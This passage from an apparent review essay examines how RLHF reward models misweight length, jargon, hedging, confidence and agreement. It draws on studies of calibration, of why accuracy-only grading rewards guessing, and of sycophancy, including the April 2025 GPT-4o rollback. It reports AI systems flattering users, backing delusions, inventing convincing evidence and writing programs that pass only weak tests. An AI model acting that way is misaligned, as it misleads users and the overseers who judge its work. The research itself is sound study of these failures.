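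Length, jargon and vagueness are clearer cases of misweighting. The reward models favored longer answers only moderately, but people favored shorter ones, so the weight on length had the wrong sign. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models' choices differed from people's more than half the time, which is worse than random guessing.

The reward models chose the sycophantic version about as often as people did, but often in different pairs, disagreeing with people in 40.6% of them. Language models acting as judges chose it about 75% to 85% of the time, which was much further from the human rate.

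### From the training data to the weights

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 of the Skywork comparisons. When only one answer was structured, it was the chosen answer 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, the figure was 54.4%. They argue that reward models amplify such small imbalances.

The jargon figures also fit a different explanation. The reward models chose the jargon version in 47.5% of the rewritten pairs, less often than jargon was preferred in the training data but far more often than human raters chose it in the same pairs. In ordinary answers, jargon may accompany expertise that people value. If a reward model learns to score the jargon itself highly, it will keep doing so even after rewriting has separated jargon from expertise. In the formula r = c · g + h, c would then include some of the value that belongs in h.

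How much credit a list gets also matters. The raters preferred a list when the content was the same, but they might not accept a wrong answer just because it came as a list. Zhang and colleagues show a case in which GPT-4, acting as a judge, ranked one answer below another, then ranked it above after they added bold text and a list to it. A reward model could match human preferences on every list in Bharadwaj and colleagues' pairs and still give lists too much weight compared with accuracy.

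RM-Bench, as *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes it, presents correct and incorrect answers in three styles, from short and plain to detailed and formatted. Each of its hard pairs contains a correct answer and an incorrect one in a more elaborate style. *BiasReducer* (2026) builds a similar test from Arena votes in which people rejected an answer that was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and had at least as much formatting.

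### Retraining on counterfactual pairs

To correct the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training comparisons in which neither answer had the feature. They rewrote the rejected answer to add the feature and still labelled it as rejected. They then retrained each model on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs, depending on the feature, and sometimes added examples from Chatbot Arena.

Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. It fell by 22.7 percentage points for vagueness, 17.0 for jargon and 3.4 for length. But it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Training on the new pairs always pushes the model to score the feature lower, which helps only if the model gave that feature too much weight. It had given structure about the right weight and sycophancy slightly too little.

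With 100 pairs per feature, only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are statistically clear. The 95% interval for the change in structure runs from −5.4 to +14.9 points, and the intervals for sycophancy and length also include zero. The two increases are in the direction we would expect from overcorrection, but the experiment is too small to show that they are real.

The researchers also retrained the models on length, jargon and vagueness together. The reward models then chose the longer version 45.2% of the time, still well above the 33.7% for human raters. They chose the jargon version just over 23% of the time, close to the human raters' 20.9%. Their scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, fell by only about 0.9%.

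### How far to trust the comparison

The human majority was often narrow. Bharadwaj and colleagues measure agreement by counting a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3. Agreement was 85.7% for vagueness and 80.7% for structure, but only 74.1% for sycophancy and 71.9% for length. Three people choosing between the versions by tossing coins would average 75%. The option to declare a tie lowers that figure somewhat, but the raters still agreed little about individual pairs on sycophancy and length. The overall rates at which people chose each version are therefore more informative than the pair-by-pair disagreements. The 40.6% disagreement on sycophancy may be due as much to inconsistent raters as to the reward models.

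Rewriting twice also does not guarantee that a pair differs only in the intended attribute. Reber and colleagues' proof covers the average difference in scores, whereas Bharadwaj and colleagues count how often one version wins. Unintended changes that cancel out on average can still decide which version wins a particular pair. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' example for length, the longer answer also adds advice to exercise for 30 minutes a day and uses more technical vocabulary. If the test pairs were similar, raters who rejected the longer version may have been objecting to its jargon.

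The paper's appendix prints the wrong instruction for the second rewrite in the structure test. The printed instruction is to remove agreeable language, as for sycophancy, and it does not mention lists. This is probably a copying error, but if the researchers used that instruction, the pairs would not isolate structure, which would weaken the finding that the reward models and human raters gave similar weight to lists.

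Raters are also only a proxy for what people want. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji found that human and model judges rated some answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Raters who read two answers to someone else's question may value a neat list more than the asker would. In *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, Caoui (2025) estimates from Arena votes that people's tastes vary mainly over style, including verbosity, tone and formatting. A reward model that matched the majority exactly could therefore still give lists too much weight for some users and too little for others.

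## Hedging and expressions of confidence

Hedging is a useful test of the two explanations because RLHF has both increased and reduced it. An early OpenAI model hedged too much after training, while training made several later models hedge less and express more confidence.

### Raters told to reward humility

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) introduced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained with RLHF. One test question was what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed. The researchers thought the pumpkin would most likely explode. GPT-3 answered that the pumpkin would pull the cannonball in because pumpkins are strong magnets. InstructGPT answered that there was "no way to accurately predict" the result and listed the factors involved before mentioning that the pumpkin might fall, crack or disintegrate.

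The researchers suspected that their instructions were partly responsible. They had told raters to reward "epistemic humility", so raters may have favored hedged answers, and the reward model may have learned to do the same. This suspicion was untested, because they did not count hedges or train a second model with different instructions.

A humble tone also didn't make InstructGPT's answers accurate. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the model first wrote that there was no clear answer, then that some experts believe eating a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state.

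### Raters who disliked hedges

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found drift in the other direction, toward confidence. When they prompted GPT-3 and Llama 2 models to express their certainty, the versions without RLHF used more weakeners (such as "I'm not sure, maybe") than strengtheners (such as "I'm 100% certain"), while the versions with RLHF used more strengtheners.

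To find the cause, they tested a reward model from the OpenAssistant project on questions about capital cities, using 30 common phrases that expressed different degrees of certainty. Plain answers scored 4.03 on average, answers with added expressions of confidence 0.82, and hedged answers −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged answers gives the plain answer a 99.7% chance of being preferred.

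The preference was much weaker in the four datasets behind this reward model, one of which is synthetic. Hedged texts won 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than strengthened ones. Plain texts won 9% more often than strengthened ones, so Zhou and colleagues concluded that raters dislike uncertainty rather than like certainty. On any reading of these percentages, the preference for plain over hedged text amounts to a score difference below 0.4. The test may account for part of the contrast with 5.89, because a hedge makes up most of an answer that only names a city but only a small part of a long answer.

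Readers may not notice the difference between a plain statement and a confident one. In another of Zhou and colleagues' experiments, 25 people saw difficult trivia questions with the opening words of an AI system's answers, and decided whether to rely on each answer or look it up. They relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on confident ones, and looked up about 90% of the hedged ones. Rewarding plain statements therefore encourages answers that readers take as certain.

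The researchers then turned the task into a game in which participants earned a point for relying on a right answer and lost one for relying on a wrong answer. When the system hedged only its wrong answers, participants decided correctly 97% of the time. In a second version, five of the first 20 answers were confident but wrong. Participants decided correctly 76% of the time in those early rounds and only 86% of the time later, although the system had stopped making such mistakes. In a third version, five of the early answers were right but hedged, and participants decided correctly 66% of the time early on and 98% later. Needless hedges did more harm at first, but participants recovered from them, whereas overconfidence still impaired their decisions after it had stopped.

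Newer reward models also penalize hedges. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five, including the OpenAssistant model and the one that then led a standard ranking. They compared answers that began "The answer is" with the same answers after "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". All five models scored wrong answers significantly higher without the hedge than with it. Hedging the right answer reduced the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one by 22.6% on average. Removing a direction associated with uncertainty from the models' internal values reduced the penalty.

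### Stated confidence and calibration

Whether a hedge is appropriate depends on how likely the answer is to be right. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, just as a forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days they gave a 70% chance of rain.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, claiming 90% confidence in 50 of its answers and 50% confidence in the other 50. If 45 of the 90% answers and 25 of the 50% answers are right, the model is perfectly calibrated. Now suppose that training rewards the 90% claim without changing the answers, and that this multiplies the odds of the model claiming 90% rather than 50% by 20, for right and wrong answers alike. The model then claims 90% confidence in about 92 answers, of which only 74% are right. It claims 50% confidence in the other eight, of which 24% are right.

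The usual measure of this failure is expected calibration error, which is the average difference between confidence and accuracy across levels of stated confidence, weighted by the number of answers at each level. In the example it rises from 0 to 0.17. Stated confidence also becomes less informative. The chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half, falls from 74% to 59%.

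Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether reward models favor high confidence. They took pairs of preferred and rejected answers from RewardBench, added a prompt asking for a confidence score from 0 to 10, and appended random scores to the answers. The reward models consistently favored an answer with a score of 7 to 10 over the same answer with a score of 0 to 3, for both preferred and rejected answers. When the rejected answer had the high score and the preferred one had the low score, the reward models chose the rejected answer far more often than they had without scores.

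The effect of training on calibration is less clear. Leng and colleagues write that ordinary PPO made calibration worse, but their Llama model's calibration error fell in nine of twelve comparisons (six tests, each with two ways of prompting). For a Mistral model that answered directly, the error rose slightly in five of six comparisons.

Separating confidence from accuracy makes the Llama results easier to understand. If a model is overconfident at every level, its calibration error equals its average stated confidence minus its accuracy, so adding the error to the accuracy gives the average confidence. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the Llama model's accuracy with step-by-step reasoning rose from 55% to 74% and its calibration error fell from 0.44 to 0.26, which implies that its average confidence rose from 98.5% to 99.6%. Its calibration improved only because its accuracy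 moved closer to confidence that was already near the maximum. By this calculation, confidence rose in all twelve Llama comparisons.

Leng and colleagues also trained a version using the same reward model but with requests for a confidence score in a quarter of the single-turn prompts. Because the reward model favored high scores, training could directly reinforce them. The table shows the Llama model's results with step-by-step reasoning on CommonsenseQA and TruthfulQA, which contains questions that invite common misconceptions.

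| | Before RLHF | Ordinary PPO | PPO with requests for confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA: accuracy | 71% | 74% | 72% |
| Calibration error | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Implied average confidence | 90% | 91% | 98% |
| TruthfulQA: accuracy | 42% | 41% | 41% |
| Calibration error | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| Implied average confidence | 86% | 88% | 96% |

When asked how confident it was, the model gave nearly every answer a high score. On a set of science questions that it answered directly, the chance that a right answer had higher stated confidence than a wrong one fell from 61% to 50%, so the scores no longer helped to tell right answers from wrong ones.

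### Why guessing beats abstaining

A reward can encourage overconfidence without favoring confident language. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that developers grade language models like students in an exam that gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank. If a guess has probability p of being right, its expected score is

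p · 1 + (1 − p) · 0 = p,

while "I don't know" always scores 0. Some guess always has a chance of being right, so abstaining is never the best choice. For someone's birthday, a random date has an expected score of 1/365, which is tiny but still better than nothing.

The incentive changes if a wrong answer loses L points. A guess is then worth p − (1 − p)L, which is above zero only if

p > L / (1 + L).

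With a penalty of 1, guessing raises the expected score if the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. With penalties of 3 and 9, the thresholds are 75% and 90%.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a shorter account of the same research, compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy alone, although it made almost three times as many errors. Any penalty above about 0.04 points per error would reverse the ranking.

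Right-or-wrong grading omits an attribute people care about, because it scores a wrong answer the same as no answer, even though a wrong answer is usually worse. This closely fits the argument behind Theorem 1. Replacing an abstention with a guess never lowers the score and sometimes raises it, so a model that maximizes the score never abstains. Answering and abstaining compete directly because a model cannot do both on the same question.

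This argument concerns test scores, which are not necessarily a model's training reward. Evaluations influence which models and methods developers choose, but OpenAI acknowledges that they do not directly cause false answers. The same incentive would apply directly in any training run that used this grading as its reward.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the research published in *Nature*, tested a simple way to reduce errors. The model answers each question twice and abstains if the answers disagree. For Gemini 3 Pro, this reduced wrong answers from 28% to 9% of the total. It also reduced right answers from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method.

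They also told Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, all from 2025, how they would score each question. When the scoring was equivalent to a penalty of 3 or 9 points per error, all four models would have done better by abstaining every time. The models answered too many questions even when the instructions stated how confident they needed to be for answering to be worthwhile.

### Hedging and vagueness

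A hedge makes the same claim with less commitment, while a vague answer makes a broader claim. Kalai and colleagues contrast "September 30" with "Sometime in autumn" as answers to a question about a birthday. Someone who is 5% sure of the date and 90% sure of the season can state the season with confidence. "Possibly September 30" is just as honest but much less useful. A test that accepts only the exact date would give the vague answer no credit, even though that answer is informative and probably true.

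The reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested favored vagueness, while those that Fein and colleagues tested penalized hedges. Together, these preferences could favor confident statements that contain little information. Such statements are less likely to be false than specific ones, but they leave out specific facts that a reader may need.

This also complicates the comparison with InstructGPT. Its pumpkin answer described the outcome as unpredictable and listed several possibilities, rather than stating a conclusion and then expressing doubt about it. That is closer to vagueness than to the short phrases that Zhou and colleagues tested, so the two directions of drift may not concern exactly the same feature.

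### Whether the reward counts the match

Even with that reservation, hedging looks like a feature that the reward misweights rather than omits. Its weight can be positive if raters follow an instruction to reward humility, or negative if they dislike uncertainty. The best support for this is that the pairs Fein and colleagues tested differ only in the hedge, yet receive different scores. The reversal is weaker evidence, because OpenAI never tested whether its instructions had caused InstructGPT's hedging. Instructions could also change the drift even if the reward omitted hedging, by changing how the reward treats features that accompany hedges.

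The match between confidence and accuracy is a separate attribute. Let k be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, let q be the stated confidence, and write the reward as

r = a·k + c·q + d·k·q + other features.

Each unit increase in confidence, q, changes the score of a wrong answer by c and the score of a right answer by c + d. People presumably want c to be negative and c + d to be positive, so that confidence hurts wrong answers and helps right ones. Leng and colleagues' results suggest that c and c + d are both positive. If d is zero, confidence changes the score by the same amount whether or not it is justified. The calibration example assumed this by multiplying the odds equally for right and wrong answers. However, Leng and colleagues counted which version won, not by how much, so d could be positive but too small. Their experiment therefore cannot settle whether the reward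 omits the match between confidence and correctness or gives it too little weight.

Raters cannot directly reward the match if they cannot check the answer. A reward based only on correctness does not count it either, because c and d are then both zero.

A reward can account for calibration even when it scores each answer alone, if the grader knows the correct answer. A single answer can't show whether a claim of 70% confidence is calibrated, but the reward can still make calibration the best policy on average. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) describes one such method, RLCR, whose reward is based on the Brier score. It subtracts (q − k)², where q is the stated confidence and k is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, claiming 70% confidence gives an average penalty of 0.7 · 0.3² + 0.3 · 0.7² = 0.21, while claiming 100% gives 0.30. The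 average penalty is lowest when q equals the true probability.

*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes subtracting a penalty of |q − k|, where q is the probability the model assigns to its chosen option and k is 1 if that option is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the model has a 70% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.42 for a calibrated q of 0.7 but only 0.30 for a q of 1. The penalty would therefore push the model toward complete certainty whenever its answer is more likely right than wrong, which is the problem it is meant to prevent.

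Even a sound measure of calibration can have bad effects if the reward gives it too much weight. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that some rewards combining correctness and calibration encourage a model to answer wrongly so that its confidence will be accurate. Suppose a right answer earns one point and the reward subtracts twice the Brier penalty. A model whose best answer has a 30% chance of being right expects 0.3 − 2 · 0.21 = −0.12 points if it gives that answer and reports 30% confidence. It can get 0 by giving an answer it knows is wrong and reporting zero confidence. If the reward subtracts the Brier penalty only once, the best answer earns 0.09 on average, which is more than the 0 for a deliberate mistake.

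These rewards need a correct answer to compare with, which open-ended requests usually lack. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* suggests using agreement among a model's repeated answers instead. Agreement would be only an approximate substitute, since a model's answers can also agree when it makes the same mistake every time.

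## Sycophancy

Shapira and colleagues define sycophancy as agreement with a false belief that the user has stated or implied. Agreeing with a true belief doesn't count, and neither does a mistake the model would have made without knowing the user's opinion. In their example, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, and adds that they think it can but aren't sure. The reply "you're basically right" is sycophantic, unlike a reply explaining that muscle cannot turn into fat.

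Other researchers use the word more broadly, to include excessive praise, emotional validation or reluctance to push back. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker et al., 2025) identified five main ways of measuring sycophancy and found that researchers had not studied whether people perceive the replies as sycophantic. The different kinds may also have different causes, so a measurement of one may be a poor guide to the others. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) studied three proposed kinds in 948 situations involving social pressure. A classifier that saw only the text identified the kind correctly 57.8% of the time, but the model's internal activations separated all three perfectly from layer 14 onward.

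### Early evidence

Anthropic's *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022) found that larger language models more often repeated a user's preferred answer. The user described their views, for example on politics, before asking each multiple-choice question. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) found that Flan-PaLM-8B repeated the user's opinion 26% more often than its base model, PaLM-8B. Google fine-tuned Flan-PaLM on example answers, without a reward model, so RLHF cannot explain that increase.

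*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta on more realistic requests. When the user questioned a correct answer and asked "Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with the largest drop for Llama 2.

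To find out whether human preferences encourage this, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of replies from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. GPT-4 compared the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃),

where φᵢ is 1 if reply A has more of feature i, −1 if reply B has more and 0 if they do not differ. Each αᵢ estimates how much a feature matters when the others stay the same. The regression predicted 71.3% of new choices correctly, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

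No feature changed a reply's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, and truthfulness also helped a reply win. A 56% chance of winning corresponds to a score difference of 0.24, about the same as the preference for longer answers in the WebGPT data. Because GPT-4 judged each reply's truthfulness, the regression controls only for errors that GPT-4 could recognize.

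Optimizing against a reward model trained partly on these data had mixed effects on sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues used Anthropic's reward model for Claude 2 to select among up to 32 replies from a version of Claude 1.3. When it selected from more replies, the chosen reply was less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model came to repeat users' mistakes about poems more often, and its feedback on a text more often matched the user's opinion. This difference is consistent with the covariance theorem, since the two experiments started from different base policies.

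Claude 2 was already somewhat sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy in 13 checkpoints from different stages of training, across five families of open models. Models trained only to predict text rarely dropped a stated answer when the user objected, but every checkpoint from a later stage sometimes did. Those later stages include supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, so this behavior can appear before a reward model has any influence.

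Shapira and colleagues argue that a base policy that is confident in its own knowledge will almost never agree with a false belief, so the reward has little to amplify. But confidence in the first answer doesn't guarantee that a model will keep it when the user objects. Yao and colleagues found that when an objection named an alternative answer, most post-trained models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones.

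### From raters' bias to a reward gap

Shapira and colleagues also work out when raters' preferences produce a reward that favors agreement. For a prompt that contains a false belief, let y₁ be a reply that agrees and y₀ a reply that corrects the user, each drawn at random from the base policy's replies of that kind. They measure the raters' bias by the average log odds of preferring agreement,

B = E[ln(P(y₁ preferred to y₀) / P(y₀ preferred to y₁))].

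They prove that if the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters' choices correctly, the reward gap between agreeing and correcting replies is positive exactly when B is positive. The proof assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can represent any set of scores. The best fit then reproduces every preference probability, so the difference between two replies' scores equals the log odds that raters prefer the first to the second. Averaging over all pairs of an agreeing and a correcting reply turns the log odds into B and the score differences into the reward gap, so the two are equal. By the covariance theorem, a positive gap means that weak optimization increases sycophancy.

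B can be negative even when raters prefer agreement in most comparisons. Suppose that 90% of agreeing replies are plausible and beat a correction 60% of the time, while the other 10% are absurd and beat it 1% of the time. Raters then prefer agreement in 54% of comparisons. But the log odds are 0.41 for the plausible replies and −4.60 for the absurd ones, so B is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09. Shapira and colleagues prove that this can happen even when raters prefer agreement in almost every comparison, provided that the remaining replies lose badly enough.

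However, a negative B guarantees less sycophancy only under weak optimization. If half of the base policy's replies in this example agree with the user and all corrections score the same, sycophancy falls slightly for values of β up to about 0.1. At β = 1, it rises to 57%, because the absurd replies have almost disappeared and the plausible ones still score higher than the corrections.

Real preferences may not fit any set of Bradley-Terry scores. Raters might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, for example. Shapira and colleagues construct a case of inconsistent preferences in which B is 0.32 but the fitted reward gap is −0.07. They also prove that the gap is at least

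B − ε / (δ(1 − δ)),

where ε is the average error in the fitted probabilities, and all the true and fitted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. With an average error of two percentage points and probabilities between 10% and 90%, B must exceed about 0.22 to guarantee a positive gap. That is almost as large as the strongest effects in Sharma and colleagues' regression, so even a small fitting error could make the guarantee useless for biases of a realistic size.

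The bias is toward whatever the user believes, so balancing the political views in a dataset would not remove it. If raters favor agreement both with users who support gun control and with users who oppose it, B is positive for both groups. A reward model can then learn to favor agreement even though the dataset is politically balanced.

### Measuring the gap

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favor agreement, using factual questions from the tests that Sharma and colleagues had released. In some prompts the user suggested an answer, and in others the user challenged the model's earlier answer. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 replies when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate and correct the user. Three open reward models, with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, scored the replies.

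All three reward models favored correction on most prompts, but they gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of them. That share was similar for all three models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

An instruction to support the user could also make the replies warmer or more assertive, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the reward models may have responded to that tone. They did not control for length or sentiment, so the replies are not counterfactual pairs. Some prompts also lack a clear false belief. One asks for the model's favorite color and suggests blue, and in one of the listed prompt types the user suggests the correct answer. If the count includes such prompts, some of the positive gaps may not reflect a preference for sycophancy.

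The researchers next used best-of-N to select from replies that a different language model wrote without special instructions. They split the prompts by the sign of the reward gap they had already measured. As N grew, sycophancy rose on prompts with a positive gap and fell on prompts with a negative one. Since the same reward model measured the gaps and selected the replies, some agreement with the theory was almost inevitable. The experiment mainly shows that gaps measured on artificial replies carried over to another model's ordinary replies.

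A version of that model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the version without it. But Shapira and colleagues took both versions from public releases instead of training one on the rewards they had measured, so the comparison can't show that those reward gaps caused the increase. In the earlier result from *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, agreement hardly affected the score and hardly changed with training, which is at least consistent with the theory.

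Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the score of any reply that agrees with a false belief. For a single prompt they derive

λ = max{0, (1/β) · ln(m₁/m₀)},

where m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(βr) over the base policy's agreeing and correcting replies. In the example with plausible and absurd replies, λ is 0.30 at β = 1, which brings sycophancy back from 57% to 50%. Of all the policies no more sycophantic than the base policy, this penalty produces the one closest in KL divergence to the ordinary RLHF result.

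They did not train a model with the penalty, so its effect on sycophancy and on the rest of a model's behavior is untested. Even in theory, it only prevents an increase and leaves the base policy's sycophancy in place. Calculating a separate λ for every prompt would also take a lot of computation, so they suggest a single value for all prompts that contain false beliefs. Developers would still need to detect agreement reliably and to know which of the users' beliefs are false. Identifying false beliefs is hardest on questions where raters can't tell either.

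### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that the model flattered users and supported even delusions and destructive ideas. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had seen that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours to complete.

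In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on April 29, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on May 2, explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

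A simple calculation shows how adding a useful signal could do this. Suppose the main signal scores a correction one point above an agreeing reply, while user ratings score the agreeing reply two points higher. If the weights are 80% for the main signal and 20% for user ratings, the correction wins by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 points. At 60% and 40%, the agreeing reply wins by 0.2 points. The main signal still scores the correction one point higher, but its weight is now too small to decide the result. OpenAI did not publish its actual weights or a training run without the new signal, and it called its diagnosis an early assessment.

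Several checks failed to stop the release. The automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but they had not flagged sycophancy, and none of the evaluations required for release measured it. OpenAI gave more weight to the favorable results and went ahead. The user trial was a particularly weak check on the new reward because its measures included the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the reward used. If users rewarded agreement during training, they would probably reward it in the trial too.

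Afterwards, OpenAI began adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It committed to blocking releases over problems with hallucination, deception, personality or other behavior, even when user trials look good. It also planned to let more volunteers test some updates before release and to give more weight to hands-on testing by its staff.

The two explanations describe different faults, and both could be true. A reward that doesn't adequately account for later interactions omits an attribute people care about. For example, a rating given just after a reply can reflect the user's pleasure at being agreed with but not a bad decision the user makes a week later. If a new signal outweighs the main one, the problem is misweighting.

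### Errors that raters cannot catch

Truth may be an omitted attribute when raters can't check it, but agreement clearly isn't one in these examples. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied whether training with such raters makes wrong answers more convincing. Its prompts did not include a user's opinion, so it measured persuasive errors rather than sycophancy.

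In one task, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with PPO against two reward models, one fitted to human judgments of similar arguments and the other to general Chatbot Arena votes. In a second task, a model wrote programs and earned a reward if its program passed the two easiest tests for the problem. The full set averaged 34 tests, so the reward omitted any failure that those two did not reveal.

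People then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. The 35 people who judged story answers could read the story and had three minutes per answer. The 10 student programmers had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Correctness hardly improved in any of the three training runs, but people approved more outputs, including more wrong ones.

| Training reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs approved before | Wrong outputs approved after |
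|---|---|---|---|
| Judgments of story arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| General chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Two easiest program tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase can't come from a change in which questions it got wrong. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, correctness improved and the remaining errors misled people far less often.

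Training also changed the form of the errors. The story model invented evidence both before and after training, but afterward its inventions were more convincing and its arguments more consistent. The incorrect programs became harder to read, and some passed every test the human judges wrote but failed much of the full test set.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, examined the code and found that the original setup was far from ordinary RLHF. The reward models for the story task saw the question, the two possible answers and the argument, but never the story, so the same text would have received the same score even if the story had supported the other answer. The trained model saw only shortened stories, and GPT-4o estimated that about 86% to 88% of them lacked enough information to answer the question. A model that cannot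 find the right answer can still earn more reward by guessing and arguing well.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, but gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. They reported that accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they took away the full story but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance and did not fall. Access to the story therefore explains most of the improvement, but not why accuracy stopped declining. They did not repeat the human evaluation, so they did not measure how persuasive the new model's remaining errors were.

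*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, an online version of the critique, includes a reply in which the original researchers defend withholding the story from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long document. This is a reasonable way to study a reward that cannot detect errors, but it exaggerates the problem for raters who can check something. Even the judges in Wen and colleagues' own evaluation had access to the story. The experiment is therefore good evidence of what can happen when a reward omits truth, but weak evidence of how often ordinary rewards omit it.

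### Whether raters want agreement

In practice, truth is often only partly hidden from raters. Suppose that raters who notice a user's mistake prefer the correction 82% of the time, and raters who don't notice it prefer the agreeing reply 62% of the time. If 10% notice, raters prefer agreement in 58% of comparisons. If more than about 27% notice, raters prefer the correction in most comparisons. The reward's weight on truth therefore depends on how many raters can recognize the error, even if all of them want accurate answers.

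An experiment by Sharma and colleagues supports this explanation. They collected 266 misconceptions and counted a misconception as more difficult if Claude 2 gave it a higher probability of being true. Raters, who could not use the internet, compared a convincing sycophantic reply to each misconception with a correction that explained why the user was wrong. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably for the more difficult misconceptions. If raters simply liked agreement, there would be no obvious reason for difficulty to matter. But these raters were judging replies to someone else, so they had less reason to enjoy agreement than a user who held the belief.

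The opposite view is that people value agreement and the reward measures this accurately. Shapira and colleagues describe sycophancy as a feature of human preferences rather than a failure of reward modeling. Users who tried the GPT-4o update seemed to like it, and human raters chose the more flattering version of an answer about half the time in the comparison with reward models. On this view, the reward includes agreement and weights it correctly by the raters' standard. The mistake is assuming that what people choose right after reading a reply is what they want from an assistant overall.

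People may, however, prefer agreeing replies without wanting agreement itself. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may favor a supportive reply even when they don't share the user's belief, or may share the belief and think the agreeing reply is correct. In the second case, raters would be trying to reward truth but misjudging it. This should happen most often when people rate replies to their own prompts, as with ChatGPT's thumbs-up button. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that independent raters would produce less sycophantic rewards, but did not test this.

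The reward model can also contain more information about truth than its ordinary score uses. Sharma and colleagues began each conversation given to the Claude 2 reward model with an exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed. The same model then consistently selected less sycophantic replies. At least in those cases, the ordinary score gave truthfulness too little weight for anyone who wants the truth.

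For the hardest misconceptions, Sharma and colleagues also selected from 4,096 replies by a model instructed to be sycophantic. The ordinary Claude 2 reward model chose a sycophantic reply about 75% of the time. A selector that always preferred truthful replies would still have chosen a sycophantic one about 25% of the time. So for roughly half of these misconceptions, the reward model chose a sycophantic reply when a truthful one was available.

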